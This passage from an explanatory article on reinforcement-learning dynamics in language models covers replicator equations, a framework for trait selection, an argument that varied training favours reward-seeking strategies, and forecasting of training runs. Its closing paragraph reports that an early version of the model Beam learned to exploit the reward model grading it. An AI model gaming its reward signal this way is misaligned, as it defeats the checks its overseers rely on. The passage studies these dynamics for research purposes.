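where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi_i$ is noise from the choice of training batch. This looks like the replicator equation, but $f_i$ is an average over other tasks and answers, weighted by how strongly an update on each one affects answer $i$. Those weights can change at every step, so the equation looks low-dimensional only as long as $f_i$ stays roughly constant.

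### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If updates carry over between tasks, a strategy that works on many tasks has an advantage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait of a model more or less common. The researchers verified the framework on different training pipelines and models. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward, though other models may earn just as much without doing so.

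The equation for Beam can illustrate why variety might have this effect. Suppose training divides a fixed number of updates equally among $N$ environments. In each one, a specialised strategy competes with a general one that earns the same reward. The specialised strategy is reinforced only in its own environment, and the general one in all of them. While both are rare, the time that a strategy needs to take off is inversely proportional to its starting frequency. The general strategy therefore wins the race if

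$$p_{\text{general}} > \frac{p_{\text{special}}}{N}.$$

With 100 environments, it can start up to 100 times rarer and still come out ahead. This threshold is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the threshold in the toy model from *Physics of RL* is also roughly straight on such a plot.

A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on how well updates transfer. If an update in one environment has only a tenth of its effect in the others, the general strategy's advantage with 100 environments falls from a factor of 100 to about 11. The reader adds that some motivations may spread because they improve faster with practice. An agent that thinks about reward might do badly at first but discover good strategies sooner, and a model that gives each strategy a fixed payoff would not capture this.

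One could measure the transfer directly by training a model in a single environment and recording how much a general strategy increases in the others. Without such a measurement, the calculation is much stronger evidence that more variety helps general strategies than it is for any particular number of environments.

### A direction or a particular run?

Small models of training have done best at questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a behaviour will spread or whether two agents will keep cycling. They can also locate thresholds, but noise in training makes these less sharp. In Stag Hunt, the replicator equation predicts that two agents will always end up hunting stags if both start with a probability of doing so above 43%. If they start at 44%, however, a few unlucky updates could take them below the threshold. For deep agents, a more realistic forecast would be the fraction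 of runs that end in stag hunting, which should rise gradually as the starting probability passes 43%.

Forecasting a single run is harder, even when the equations are exact. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato and colleagues showed that replicator dynamics can be chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors. When the dynamics are chaotic, even a much better model of the agents could not forecast a run for long.

Forecasts based on the start of the same run have done better. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from a rank-one part of the change in each weight matrix, meaning a single column times a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that reduces almost 17 million numbers to about 8,000. The rank-one part changes almost linearly during training, so one can extrapolate its final value from early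 checkpoints. In experiments with 13 language models and 10 algorithms, this made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

Such an extrapolation assumes that the rest of the run resembles its beginning. In the first version of Beam's conversation training, the score on a separate test rose early and then collapsed because the model had learned to exploit the reward model that graded its responses. An extrapolation from the weights before the peak would probably not have predicted the collapse.
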